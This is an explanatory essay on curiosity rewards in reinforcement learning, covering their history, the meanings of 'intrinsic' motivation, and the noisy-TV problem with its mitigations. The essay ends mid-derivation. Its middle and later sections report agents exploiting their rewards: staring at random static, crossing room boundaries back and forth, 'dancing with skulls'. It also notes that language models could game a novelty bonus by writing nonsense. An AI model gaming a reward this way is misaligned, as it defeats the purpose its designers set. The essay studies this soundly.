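# Exploitable curiosity rewards and whether they show that artificial "intrinsic" motivation is a designed proxy

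## What a curiosity reward is and why its failures matter

A curiosity reward is a score that a learning program receives for meeting something new, surprising or instructive, whatever its assigned task. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided only by numerical scores. Most of these scores measure progress at a task, such as points in a video game or a robot arm's distance from the object it should grasp. Researchers add a curiosity reward when the task alone gives the program too little to learn from. They have done this for thirty-five years, and it is well known that a program can often collect the reward by doing something useless. Engineers treat this as a practical nuisance, but it also raises a philosophical question, because it seems to show that the curiosity is the designer's and not the program's.

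### Agents, policies and rewards

The agent is the program that acts, and its environment is everything it interacts with. In the standard setup, described in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022), the agent observes the state of the environment at each step and picks an action. A reward function then turns what happens to the agent into a numerical score. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has seen, and the agent learns by changing this policy to increase its total score.

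In a maze with ten junctions in a row, each junction offers three paths. Only one is correct, and a wrong turn ends the attempt. The reward function gives 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else. A policy that picks at random reaches the exit about once in 59,000 attempts (3^10 = 59,049). Until it succeeds, every attempt scores zero, so the learning algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

Timing matters too. Most algorithms discount, which means that they count a reward for less the later it arrives. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the agent learns to maximise the return,

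G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward for the next move, R₂ the reward for the move after it, and so on. At γ = 0.9 the exit's reward, which arrives on the tenth move, contributes 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return from the entrance. An agent with γ = 0 would count only the very next reward, and one with γ near 1 would be far-sighted. As Yuan notes, a discount factor below 1 also keeps the sum finite, provided the individual rewards stay within bounds.

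### Adding a second term

Researchers use harsher test environments than this toy example. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) uses a three-dimensional maze where only the goal earns a reward, and even a perfect policy needs about 350 steps to reach it from the farthest room. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), agents started at the far end of a similar nine-room maze. Agents that learned from the goal reward alone never found the goal in any trial, while agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

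A designer could instead reward partial progress, such as each correct turn. But that requires knowing the route, somebody has to repeat the work for every new environment, and Burda and colleagues call it a notoriously hard engineering problem. A curiosity reward does not require knowing the route, because it rewards the agent for seeing something new. In the ten-junction maze, an agent that stumbles as far as the third junction for the first time earns a reward, though the exit is still far off. Its policy shifts towards reaching that junction. After enough visits the third junction is familiar and yields little reward, so the agent gets more from reaching the fourth, and it continues this way until it happens on the exit.

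Researchers usually keep the task reward and add the curiosity reward to it. In the notation used here, the general form that Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, give is

r = r_task + b × r_curiosity.

The weight b sets how much one unit of curiosity reward counts relative to task reward. At b = 0.01, a hundred units of curiosity reward count as much as reaching the exit once. At b = 0, the agent again has to find the exit by chance, and when b is very large, reaching the exit hardly matters.

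In practice, people have picked b by convenience or by trial. Burda and colleagues used 0.01, without tuning it, on five Atari video games with rare rewards, and scores improved in four of them. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, tried a coarse range of values and settled on 0.05. The two values can't be compared directly because Burda's team measured curiosity by prediction error and Bellemare's by a kind of visit count, which have different units.

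The task and curiosity rewards can also have different discount factors and end at different times. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) estimated the two returns separately. They ended the task return at "game over" but let the curiosity return continue into the next game. They reasoned that a player who tries a risky jump to reach a suspected secret room loses little by failing, apart from the tedium of replaying the start of the game. If "game over" also ended the curiosity return, the agent might learn to avoid such risks.

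Researchers have used three families of formulas for r_curiosity. Prediction-error rewards equal the difference between what the agent's model of its environment predicted and what the agent then observed. Count and novelty rewards are larger when the agent has encountered an observation, or a similar one, less often. Learning-progress and information-gain rewards measure how much the agent's predictions improve or its beliefs change, so an error that never shrinks should, in principle, produce no reward.

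### From 1991 to the present

The history starts with two papers by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, based on work at the Technical University of Munich. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, Schmidhuber (1991) proposed rewarding a controller whenever its world model, which learns to predict what will happen next, made a wrong prediction. As the model improved on a given situation, the rewards there would disappear, and the controller would become "bored" and turn to parts of the environment that the model could not yet predict.

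*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) immediately identified the flaw in rewarding prediction errors. In a partly random environment, the controller will settle on whatever is inherently unpredictable and keep earning reward there, although its model cannot improve. The paper proposed rewarding changes in the reliability of the predictions instead of the errors themselves. It also added this curiosity reward to any external reward, so the combined formula is as old as the field. In a simulated world of 100 states, with some random and some fixed reactions, the revised system reduced its errors on the fixed part up to ten times faster than random search did. That world is very small, and random search is a weak baseline. Still, the two proposals have remained the basic alternatives, and *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), a paper on training world models, presents them side by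 side as "Curiosity V1" and "Curiosity V2".

Count-based methods developed separately and more mathematically. An agent can count its visits to each state and receive a bonus for rarely visited ones if the environment has few enough states to list, and theorists had proved guarantees for such schemes by 2008. These counts are no use when the agent sees the world as images, because it hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice. Bellemare and colleagues addressed this in 2016 with pseudo-counts, which use a probability model to estimate how often the agent has seen something like the current image. They tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game full of traps in which most earlier agents had scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, their agent consistently got through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

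Prediction error returned the following year, when Pathak and colleagues used it as the only reward for training an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* The agent crossed a significant portion of the first level. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) credits that paper with reviving interest in the approach. In August 2018, Burda and colleagues trained the same kind of agent in 54 environments, again without task reward. One version scored more points than a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In October, Burda and colleagues published results for random network distillation, a method that measures novelty by how badly one neural network imitates another. They reported that an agent trained with it often found 22 of the 24 rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge* and occasionally finished the level.

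These results are striking, but they come from games. The August paper itself suggests that curious agents do well there because designers lay games out so that seeking novelty helps a player progress. In a few of the games, where the score had little to do with exploring, the curious agent did worse than one that acted at random.

Curiosity rewards are now used to train large language models, the text-generating programs behind current AI assistants. Training these models to reason runs into the maze problem again because, as the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains, typically only the final answer earns a reward, not the many steps before it. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) gave a model a bonus for answers to which it assigned a low probability, whether correct or not, and gained about three points on the AIME, a mathematics competition. A model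 could raise this bonus by writing improbable nonsense, so they capped the bonus at a fraction of the task reward and reduced its weight as training went on.

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, were warier still of rewarding novelty. Their agents do household chores in a text simulation and buy things from a simulated web shop. An agent receives a small penalty for a step that turns up nothing new but no bonus for one that does, since too strong an incentive for novelty may lead it into varied and irrelevant behaviour.

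Researchers disagree about whether any of this should be called curiosity. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues including Schmidhuber, 2026) reserves the word for systems that predict how their environment will respond, improve those predictions as they go, and choose actions for the sake of that improvement. By this definition, the bonus of Dai and colleagues rewards the wrong thing, because it measures a model's surprise at its own output rather than at anything in the world.

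### The noisy television and the inference from it

Suppose a maze contains a television showing random static. An agent rewarded for prediction error can never learn to predict the next frame, so it keeps earning reward by watching and may never leave. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, though a repeatedly tossed coin would have the same effect. Pathak and colleagues take the example from a 2010 paper by Schmidhuber. In 2018, Burda and colleagues called it "a common thought experiment" and built a noisy TV in a simulated maze.

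In the ten-junction maze, whether the agent gets trapped depends on b. Suppose the agent knows the corridors so well that they no longer surprise it, and a television at the entrance produces one unit of prediction error per step. With γ = 0.9, watching forever is worth b × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10b, while walking to the exit is worth about 0.39. At b = 0.01 the agent does better to walk. At b = 0.1 it does better to stay. Staying is then the best policy for the reward function its designers wrote, so the agent has made no error of reasoning or learning. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), a theoretical treatment of such bonuses, calls watching the television a "reward-hacking policy", since it maximises the reward but defeats the reward's purpose.

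An agent can raise a curiosity reward by staring at static, which teaches it nothing. This may seem to show that the reward was only a designer's formula standing in for curiosity, not the agent's own curiosity, and that the agent itself does not care about what the formula stands for.

This inference bears on a debate that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began with *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which argued that human understanding rests on needs and concerns that programs lack. A program that explores without any task looks like the start of a counterexample, since something appears to matter to it. The counterexample fails if the program's fixation on static proves that the concern was the designer's all along, but if the fixation proves only that someone chose a poor formula, defenders of Dreyfus need a different argument.

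## Three meanings of "intrinsic"

Researchers usually call curiosity rewards "intrinsic", a word with at least three meanings in this literature. It can describe an activity that someone does for its own sake rather than for a separate result. It can describe a reward that arises inside the agent rather than outside it. It can also describe a reward function that is the agent's own rather than one somebody else chose. Whether the label contradicts the inference from the noisy television, that the reward belongs to the designer, depends on which meaning is intended.

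### Doing something for its own sake

The term comes from psychology. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) defines intrinsic motivation as doing an activity "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence". A child who does a jigsaw for fun is intrinsically motivated, but would be extrinsically motivated if they did it because an aunt had promised them a pound. A later review, *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective* (Ryan and Deci, 2020), gives play, exploration and curiosity as typical examples of intrinsic motivation.

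Psychologists needed the concept of intrinsic motivation because animals kept doing things that the theories of the 1940s could not explain. Clark Hull's drive theory traced all behaviour to bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, or to things an animal had learned to associate with satisfying them. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes hungry rats that sometimes explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating, rats that crossed electrified grids to reach new places, and monkeys that pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window. It is hard to explain this behaviour by supposing that the animals had learned to like exploring because it had led to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned any such association. Learned associations also fade unless the animal keeps getting the food, but the appeal of exploring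 does not fade.

Experimenters often measure intrinsic motivation by giving people a task, telling them after a while that they need not continue, and leaving them alone with the task and other things to do. They treat more time spent on the task during this period as a sign of stronger intrinsic motivation. Payment tends to reduce that time. Ryan and Deci cite a meta-analysis in which almost every kind of tangible reward that people expected for performing a task undermined their intrinsic motivation for it.

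Curiosity rewards don't have this weakness. A larger task reward may draw the agent elsewhere, but it doesn't change the curiosity reward for a given surprise. Engineers took the term "intrinsic" from psychologists but adopted little of the psychology behind it.

Barto rejects the common perception that a reinforcement learning agent, which does everything for reward, cannot do anything for its own sake. His reason is that the learning algorithm works the same way wherever the reward comes from. When someone enjoys a puzzle, Ryan and Deci do not count the satisfaction as a separable consequence, because it comes from the puzzle itself. Similarly, an agent earns a prediction-error reward from the surprising observation itself, and nothing further has to follow. However, the agent need not enjoy anything, and maximising a number is no evidence that it does. A curiosity reward therefore matches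 the structure of Ryan and Deci's definition, but perhaps not the experience they had in mind.

### Intrinsic does not mean internal

When roboticists and computer scientists took up the term, some of them used "intrinsic" as another word for "internal". The roboticists Oudeyer and Kaplan (2008), in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, call this a confusion. In their terms, a motivation is internal if the organism itself produces the reward, and external if the reward comes from outside, for example from other people. Whether it is intrinsic depends on the kind of reward, not on where the reward originates. They imagine a child who does homework thoroughly, for one of three reasons:

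- The child wants to avoid punishment by the parents. This motivation is external and extrinsic.
- The child believes that the homework will help in getting a dream job years later. This motivation is internal but still extrinsic.
- The child finds a mathematics problem as much fun as a video game. This motivation is internal and intrinsic.

Nobody is pressuring the child who does homework to get a dream job, so the motivation is internal, but the homework is still only a means to something else. Being internal is therefore not enough to make a motivation intrinsic. It may well be necessary, since Oudeyer and Kaplan give no example of a motivation that is both intrinsic and external, and it is hard to think of one.

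Oudeyer and Kaplan are not satisfied with "for its own sake" either, because they think a definition based on the absence of a further purpose can be circular. If the only sign that a child finds puzzles satisfying in themselves is that the child does them for no other reason, then saying that the child does them for their own sake explains nothing. Someone building a robot also needs a quantity that the robot can compute.

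They take that quantity from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who argued in the 1960s that exploration depends above all on properties such as novelty, surprisingness, incongruity, complexity and ambiguity. He called these "collative" because each depends on collating, or comparing, pieces of information. A sound is novel only compared with sounds heard before, and an event is surprising only compared with what the observer expected. In a complex pattern, seeing one part leaves the observer uncertain about the next. This uncertainty is subjective, so the same picture can surprise one person and bore another. Berlyne contrasted these properties with extrinsic sources of motivation such as hunger, thirst and pain, which involve organs other than the senses and the nervous system.

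Oudeyer and Kaplan call an activity intrinsically motivating for an agent if its interest depends mainly on comparing information from different stimuli, "independently of their semantics", meaning regardless of what the stimuli stand for. Suppose a robot's model predicts that a sensor will read 0.7, but the sensor reads 0.2. The squared prediction error is 0.5², or 0.25, whether the sensor measures light, temperature or battery charge. A reward of 0.25 for this error is therefore intrinsic. A reward for keeping the battery above half full is not, because it depends on the sensor measuring battery charge. Both rewards could run on the same chip in the robot. Oudeyer and Kaplan's own example of a motivation that is not intrinsic is the search for food or water to keep the body in balance.

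The definition covers more than prediction error. Oudeyer and Kaplan also include "competence-based" rewards, which depend on how closely a robot's results match the goals it sets itself, and "morphological" rewards, which depend only on relations among its current sensor readings and require no learning. They list these rewards without judging what behaviour each would produce.

The definition deliberately leaves out meaning, so an agent that stares at a noisy television to collect prediction errors is intrinsically motivated, even though the random static means nothing. The agent's behaviour may be useless, but that does not make its motivation extrinsic. The survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) still treats this definition as the more rigorous one.

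### Where the reward comes from

The line between inside and outside is less clear than it looks. The usual diagram of reinforcement learning has one box for the agent and one for its environment. The critic, the component that computes the reward, is in the environment's box, so in this diagram every reward comes from outside the agent, including a reward for curiosity.

*Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills* (Barto, Singh and Chentanez, 2004) proposed a different diagram, which also appears in a companion paper, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Barto and Chentanez, 2004). The diagram divides the environment into an external environment, which is the world beyond the organism's body, and an internal environment, which is everything inside the organism except the component that learns from reward. The internal environment includes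 the critic, memories, accumulated knowledge and bodily conditions such as blood sugar.

In the new diagram, the external environment produces a sensation. The critic combines it with the condition of the body and the contents of memory, and issues a reward. The learning component receives the reward and the current state and makes a decision, which the rest of the organism turns into a physical action on the environment.

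Singh and colleagues write that "the critic is in an animal's head." A pat on the head comes from outside, but it is only a stimulus until the animal's nervous system converts it into a reward. Barto makes the same point in a later chapter, using the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz's distinction between rewards, which are objects or events that make us come back for more, and reward signals, which certain neurons produce in response. A piece of food is a reward, but the learning component receives only the signal, so in this sense all of an animal's rewards are internal.

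But if all rewards are internal, being internal cannot distinguish curiosity from hunger. Barto considers a different distinction, in which events in the outside world trigger extrinsic rewards and purely inner activity triggers intrinsic ones, but concludes that the two kinds lie on a continuum. An extrinsic reward can also depend on the state of the body, since water is rewarding to a thirsty animal, and curiosity usually begins with some object in the world.

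The field's standard textbook, which Barto wrote with Richard Sutton, appears to contradict the new diagram because it always treats the computation of reward as external to the agent. Its general rule is that anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment. Reward must belong there because it defines the agent's task. If a maze gives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit, an agent that could set its own reward would give itself 1 at the entrance and never need to learn the route.

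The two pictures don't contradict each other, because in the textbook "agent" means only the part that learns and decides, not the whole animal or robot. Even a person's muscles and sense organs count as environment, since the boundary is the limit of the agent's absolute control rather than the surface of the body. The textbook also acknowledges that animals and robots presumably compute their rewards inside their bodies. The critic is therefore outside the agent but inside the organism, which is also how Barto reconciles the two pictures.

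A prediction-error reward fits this arrangement. It depends on the agent's model of the world, which is as internal as any part of a program, but Barto notes that even this model can count as part of the learning component's environment, along with the robot's memories and beliefs. The agent can collect more reward by walking to the television, but it cannot change the rule that converts errors into reward. A trapped agent is therefore exploiting its reward function without tampering with it.

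The textbook rule places every reward function beyond the agent's control, which can seem to show that someone else designed it, but does not. The same rule applies to hunger. A hungry animal cannot decide that an empty stomach will feel good, and it does not follow that somebody chose this for the animal.

### Who chose the reward function

Singh and colleagues built an agent whose reward was internal but still chosen by someone else. Engineers normally write a new reward function for each problem, such as 1 for winning at backgammon and 0 for losing. An animal's motivational system does not need rebuilding for each new problem, and Singh's group wanted an agent with the same advantage.

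They placed it in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey that cried out under certain conditions. Whenever a "salient" event occurred, the agent received a curiosity reward of

r_curiosity = τ(1 − P),

where P is the probability that its model had given to the event and τ is a constant. With τ = 1, switching on the light earns 0.9 when the model gives that event a probability of 0.1, and only 0.05 once the probability has risen to 0.95. The agent learned to work the light first, lost interest as the reward shrank, and went on to harder things. Making the monkey cry out took 14 steps, including turning the light on to find the music block and off again afterwards. An agent with the curiosity reward learned this much more easily than one that received a reward only when the monkey cried.

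The critic in this agent is inside the "organism", and the agent gets its reward from surprise. But the researchers, rather than the agent, decided that changes in light and sound would count as salient, and hardwired this into the program. They also chose the formula and the value of τ.

People can also have internal motives that they don't experience as fully their own. In what Ryan and Deci call "introjected" motivation, for example, a person acts to avoid guilt or to protect their self-esteem. A student may do homework because she values the career it leads to. Even if she has made that value thoroughly her own, her motivation is still extrinsic, because the homework is a means. Ryan and Deci therefore rank four kinds of extrinsic motivation by how far the person has adopted them, from compliance with rewards and punishments to full agreement with the person's other values.

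Their ranking, however, concerns whether an agent endorses a value, which is a separate question from who originated it. A daughter may take a value from her parents and later endorse it on reflection. An ordinary curious agent has a policy and a model of its environment, but no way to examine its reward function and accept or reject it, so the only question left is who chose the function.

Recent work on reinforcement learning often conflates these meanings. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) clearly defines a reward as intrinsic if it depends only on what the agent observes in its lifetime and not on hidden properties of the environment. This definition rules out rewarding a maze agent for its distance from an exit it cannot see, but it does not specify who wrote the reward formula. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is less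 precise. It associates extrinsic reward with outside sources, such as goals set by a supervisor, and intrinsic motivation with an agent's "innate" drive to explore. A reader could easily conclude that no supervisor had set the drive to explore.

The oddest use of the term comes from research on language models. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines an intrinsic reward as one that the learner assigns to its own experience, but applies the term to rewards for putting reasoning and answers inside the correct tags. Engineers chose those tags so that a checking program could read the answer. The model has no evident reason to produce them for their own sake, and they have nothing to do with novelty or surprise. "Intrinsic" here seems to mean little more than "additional to the reward for a correct answer".

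Asking the three questions separately gives different answers for different motives:

| Case | Is the activity for its own sake? | Does the reward arise inside the agent? | Is the reward function free of an outside author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | No. Eating serves to restore the body's balance. | Yes. The nervous system produces it. | Yes, if evolution does not count as an author. |
| Solving puzzles for fun | Yes. The satisfaction comes from the puzzle. | Yes. The nervous system produces it. | Yes, with the same proviso. |
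| A game score used as reward | No. The agent plays to obtain a particular result. | No. The game program works it out. | No. The game's designers set the points, and a researcher made them the reward. |
| A prediction-error reward | Yes, by Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition. | Yes. It depends on the errors of the agent's own model. | No. A researcher chose the formula. |

Hunger shows why "internal" is a poor translation of "intrinsic". *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likens agents that earn reward for keeping bodily quantities in balance to curious agents, because both compute their rewards internally. But Oudeyer and Kaplan use the search for food as their standard example of a motivation that is not intrinsic. Gianluca Baldassarre's definition separates hunger from curiosity by where in the organism each originates. As *Learning autonomy in two or three steps* (2013)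 reports it, extrinsic motivations depend on needs that arise in the body's organs, and intrinsic ones depend on changes in knowledge and skill that the brain detects in itself.

The entry for the game score depends on the set-up. A person who enjoys a high score produces that enjoyment internally, as the diagram of the critic in the animal's head implies, whereas a program that receives the score directly as its reward gets that reward from outside. An engineer could instead have the program read the digits off the screen and reward itself for every new point. That reward would be intrinsic by Belikov's definition because it would depend only on what the program observed, although the game's designers would still decide what earned a point.

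The prediction-error reward is both intrinsic and designed by someone other than the agent. It is intrinsic because the agent needs no further result from the surprising observation, and because the size of the reward depends on the agent's own model. But a researcher decided to reward surprise. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* (2018) treats the two descriptions as compatible. It classes intrinsic motivation as a kind of "engineered reward" and adds that such a signal may arise because a task is inherently interesting to the agent.

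## Prediction error and the noisy television

Some of an agent's prediction errors come from ignorance and shrink as it learns, while others come from randomness in its surroundings and never shrink. A curiosity reward based on prediction error counts both kinds equally. The noisy TV problem follows from this in a few lines of algebra, but removing the random errors from the reward has proved much harder.

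### From observation to reward

The agent computes its reward in three steps. First, it compresses what it sees into a shorter list of numbers, called features. Pathak and colleagues, for example, turn four consecutive frames of 42 by 42 pixels, about 7,000 numbers, into 288 features. Next, a neural network called the forward model predicts the features of the next observation from the current features and the agent's chosen action. Finally, the agent acts and compares the predicted features with the actual ones.

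The simplest comparison adds up the squared errors of all the features. A more general choice is surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to what happened. An event with a probability of 1/2 earns a reward of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 earns 3 bits. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues define the reward as surprisal but use squared error in practice. The two are the same, apart from a scale factor and an added constant, when the model's forecast is a bell curve of fixed width around its prediction.

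Because the forward model keeps improving, the reward for an event changes while the policy is still learning to collect it, which makes training unstable. Burda and colleagues therefore looked for features that would stay stable during training. They also wanted the features to be compact without losing important information. Raw pixels did badly in every environment, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the error. Features from an untrained network with random weights did surprisingly well. Agents using them outscored a randomly acting agent in 70 per cent of the Atari games, almost as many as with the learned features that Pathak's team had introduced.

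### The part of the error that stays

Suppose that the next observation is a single number x. Let m be its average value, given the current state and action, and let f be the model's prediction. The error can be split in two:

x − f = (x − m) + (m − f).

Squaring this gives (x − m)², (m − f)² and a cross term, 2(x − m)(m − f). The cross term averages out to zero, because x − m does. What remains is

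expected squared error = (m − f)² + Var(x).

The first part is the model's error, which disappears once the model predicts the average. The second is the variance of the outcome. It does not contain f, so improving the model cannot reduce it. If a fair coin counts as 0 for tails and 1 for heads, the best prediction is 0.5, and the agent keeps receiving a reward of 0.25 per toss forever.

Expected surprisal splits in the same way, into the entropy of the outcome, which measures how random the outcome is, and a penalty for the model's wrong probabilities. If a television has eight equally likely channels, a model that gives one channel a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/14 has an expected surprisal of about 3.46 bits. Learning the right probabilities removes the penalty of about 0.46 bits but leaves the 3 bits of entropy.

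Even the model's own error may not disappear completely. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) divide it further into bias, which remains because the model is the wrong kind, and variance, which comes from limited data. They argue that a curious agent should look for the variance, but it observes only the total error. The trap can also occur without true randomness. Burda and colleagues note that a poor learning algorithm, a model that is too simple or missing information has the same effect. A card game that shuffles with a secret but fixed rule is deterministic, but an agent that cannot work out the rule will find it as rewarding as television static.

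It is easy to see how this traps an agent. Suppose that the eight-channel television switches at random on every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching it for ever is worth

3 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 3 / 0.01 = 300 bits.

Suppose the agent could instead visit a new room at each step. The rooms resemble each other, so the model predicts each one better than the last, and the rewards are 6, 3, 1.5 bits and so on. Even without discounting, the total reward from infinitely many such rooms cannot exceed 12 bits.

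The agent does best by exploring briefly and then staying at the television. Putting off the television by one step loses 1 per cent of 300 bits, or 3 bits. The first room yields 6, so it is worth seeing first. The second yields exactly 3, so visiting it makes no difference, and every later room yields less. Making the agent more far-sighted doesn't help, because a step away from the television loses 3 bits at any discount factor. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) proves a similar result for a small environment with a random display.

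### Building the television

Burda and colleagues used 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two simulated robotics tasks, a game of Pong with curious agents on both sides, and two versions of a maze, with and without a television. In the main experiments, they used the game score only to measure what the agents had learned. They also hid the end of each game from the agents. An agent that earns a point for every step it stays alive will do well at some games, so a "game over" signal could have revealed part of the task.

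The agents learned to stay alive because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks out bricks, each hit left a more complicated pattern of bricks, so curiosity alone raised the score. The *Mario* agent got through more than 11 levels when the researchers ran 2,048 copies of the game in parallel. In *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator, and the screen began to cycle through random background colours.

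Burda and colleagues saw no noisy-TV effect in any of the games, so they tested for it in the nine-room maze by adding a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. The agent could also move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. In this experiment, the agents received a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal as well as the curiosity reward. One group of agents used random features and the other used Pathak's learned features.

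The television drastically slowed learning with both kinds of features, but after long enough training some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. The task reward may explain this, since an agent that happens to reach the goal a few times gets a reward that competes with the television, whereas a purely curious agent gets no task reward. The experiment therefore confirms that the television attracts the agent, but it doesn't show the agent staying there forever, as the calculation with the eight channels suggests it would.

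The trap in this test is also artificial. The researchers put the television in the maze because ordinary games had not produced the problem. But unmodified games soon turned out to contain traps too, so the problem can't be assumed to be rare.

### Features that leave out the noise

The learned features in this experiment were supposed to prevent this kind of distraction. Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can't predict where each leaf will be in the next image, so a pixel-based reward would keep it curious about the leaves forever, although they make no difference to it. Pathak's team divides the causes of change in an image into things the agent controls, things it doesn't control but that can affect it, such as a car with another driver, and things that it doesn't control and that don't affect it, such as the leaves. Good features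 should represent the first two and leave out the third.

To find such features, they train a second network, the inverse model, to predict which action the agent took between two consecutive observations, given the features of both. If the view has shifted to the right, the agent probably turned left. The leaves give no clue to the action, so including them in the features wouldn't help the network predict it. The forward model then makes its predictions in terms of these features alone, and the reward is its squared error times a constant.

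The researchers tested this by replacing 40 per cent of the agent's view with white noise in a maze where the goal was 270 steps away. The agent with inverse-dynamics features still learned to reach the goal. An agent that predicted pixels did much worse, although it had solved the same maze without the noise. The researchers also tried replacing the curiosity reward with random numbers drawn from several distributions. None of those agents reached the goal, so a fluctuating reward alone does not explain the benefit.

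The white noise in this test appeared regardless of what the agent did. Burda's television changed channel when the agent pressed a button, and this defeats the method. To infer the button press from two observations, the inverse model has to detect that the picture has changed, and the simplest way to do so is to give different channels different features. The forward model then has to predict which channel will come next, which it can't do, so the agent is rewarded for the error every time it presses the button. Hou and colleagues therefore distinguish "state noise", which is already present in the environment, from "action-triggered noise".

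Burda and colleagues point out that inverse-dynamics features may also leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. For example, representing a car heading towards the agent does little to help the inverse model predict which action the agent just took, so the features may omit the car, although Pathak's team wanted them to include such things.

A prediction-error reward can also fail when there is too little error left to reward. Pathak's team trained an agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* and then continued its training on the third, which was much harder. The agent could not get past a certain point. It could already predict everything before that point, so it received almost no reward, and its policy gradually degraded. The agent ended up worse at the third level than it had been before the extra training.

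### Random network distillation and the skulls

In October 2018 Burda and colleagues changed what the agent has to predict. Their method, random network distillation, uses two networks. The target network has fixed random weights and turns each image into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The predictor network learns to reproduce the target's output for images the agent has seen. The reward is the squared difference between the two outputs. It is large for unfamiliar images because neural networks usually make bigger errors on inputs unlike their training data.

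This method doesn't require the agent to predict the future. An image of a coin showing heads always produces the same output from the target. After enough tosses, the predictor can reproduce the outputs for both heads and tails, so the coin stops producing reward even though the next toss is still uncertain. The eight-channel television likewise stops producing reward once the predictor has learned the outputs for its eight pictures.

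The paper lists four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and a training process that fails to find the best model. The agent should be looking for the first. Random network distillation is meant to eliminate the second and third, because the target is deterministic and the predictor is powerful enough to copy it. But if the predictor copied the target perfectly, the reward would be zero even for new images. To check whether the error still reflects novelty, the team trained predictors on handwritten digits, mostly zeros with varying numbers of one other digit. Predictors that had seen fewer examples of the other digit made larger errors on new examples of it, as they should if the error measures novelty.

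The researchers also ran a version that predicted the next observation from the current one and the action, and left the rest of the system unchanged. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, this forward-prediction agent finished training with an average score of 400, compared with 8,152 for random network distillation and 2,497 for an agent with no curiosity reward. On *Private Eye*, the forward-prediction agent scored 33 and the distillation agent 8,666. Their scores on *Venture* were close, at 1,712 for forward prediction and 1,859 for distillation.

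The low score in *Montezuma's Revenge* came from an accidental version of the noisy television. The researchers used "sticky actions" to keep agents from memorising a sequence of moves. With sticky actions, the game sometimes repeats the previous action at random instead of carrying out the new one. The forward-prediction agent learned to go back and forth between two rooms. Close to the boundary, it could not predict whether one more step would leave it in the same room or take it into the next, which looks completely different, so each crossing produced a large error that no learning could remove. The team saw similar behaviour in *Private Eye* and *Pitfall!*.

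The distillation agent avoided this trap, but once it had collected all the task rewards it knew how to get reliably, it often kept interacting with things that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls". They suggest it might happen because such dangerous situations are hard to get into, so they remain rare in the agent's experience compared with safe ones.

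If that is right, the agent was exploiting its reward without random noise. The target network always gives the same output for the same image of a skull, so the predictor could learn it. But an agent that makes a mistake near a skull dies, so it gains experience of skulls slowly. The reward should eventually fade with practice, unlike the reward from a random television. Until it does, a skull that the agent has already jumped over many times can yield more reward than an ordinary corridor. This explanation remains a guess, since the paper reports what the agent did but does not test why.

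The agent's habit of leaping over skulls also shows how hard it can be to say when a curiosity reward has failed. A person who kept doing this after finishing the easy parts of a game would seem to be playing, and might well be getting better. The agent's behaviour counts as exploitation only because its designers wanted it to find new rooms.

### Subtracting the noise

Another approach keeps the forward model and estimates how much of its error is irreducible. *Escaping Stochastic Traps* introduced "aleatoric mapping agents", and the fuller version of 2022, *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, tested them against more competitors. The network in these agents makes two predictions about each number in the next observation, its average μ and its variance v. The reward is

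(x − μ)² − ηv,

where η sets how much of the predicted variance to subtract. For the coin, a trained network predicts μ = 0.5 and v = 0.25. With η = 1 the reward for each toss is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

A network could escape every error by declaring everything unpredictable, so the training has to discourage this. It minimises

(x − μ)² / v + λ log v.

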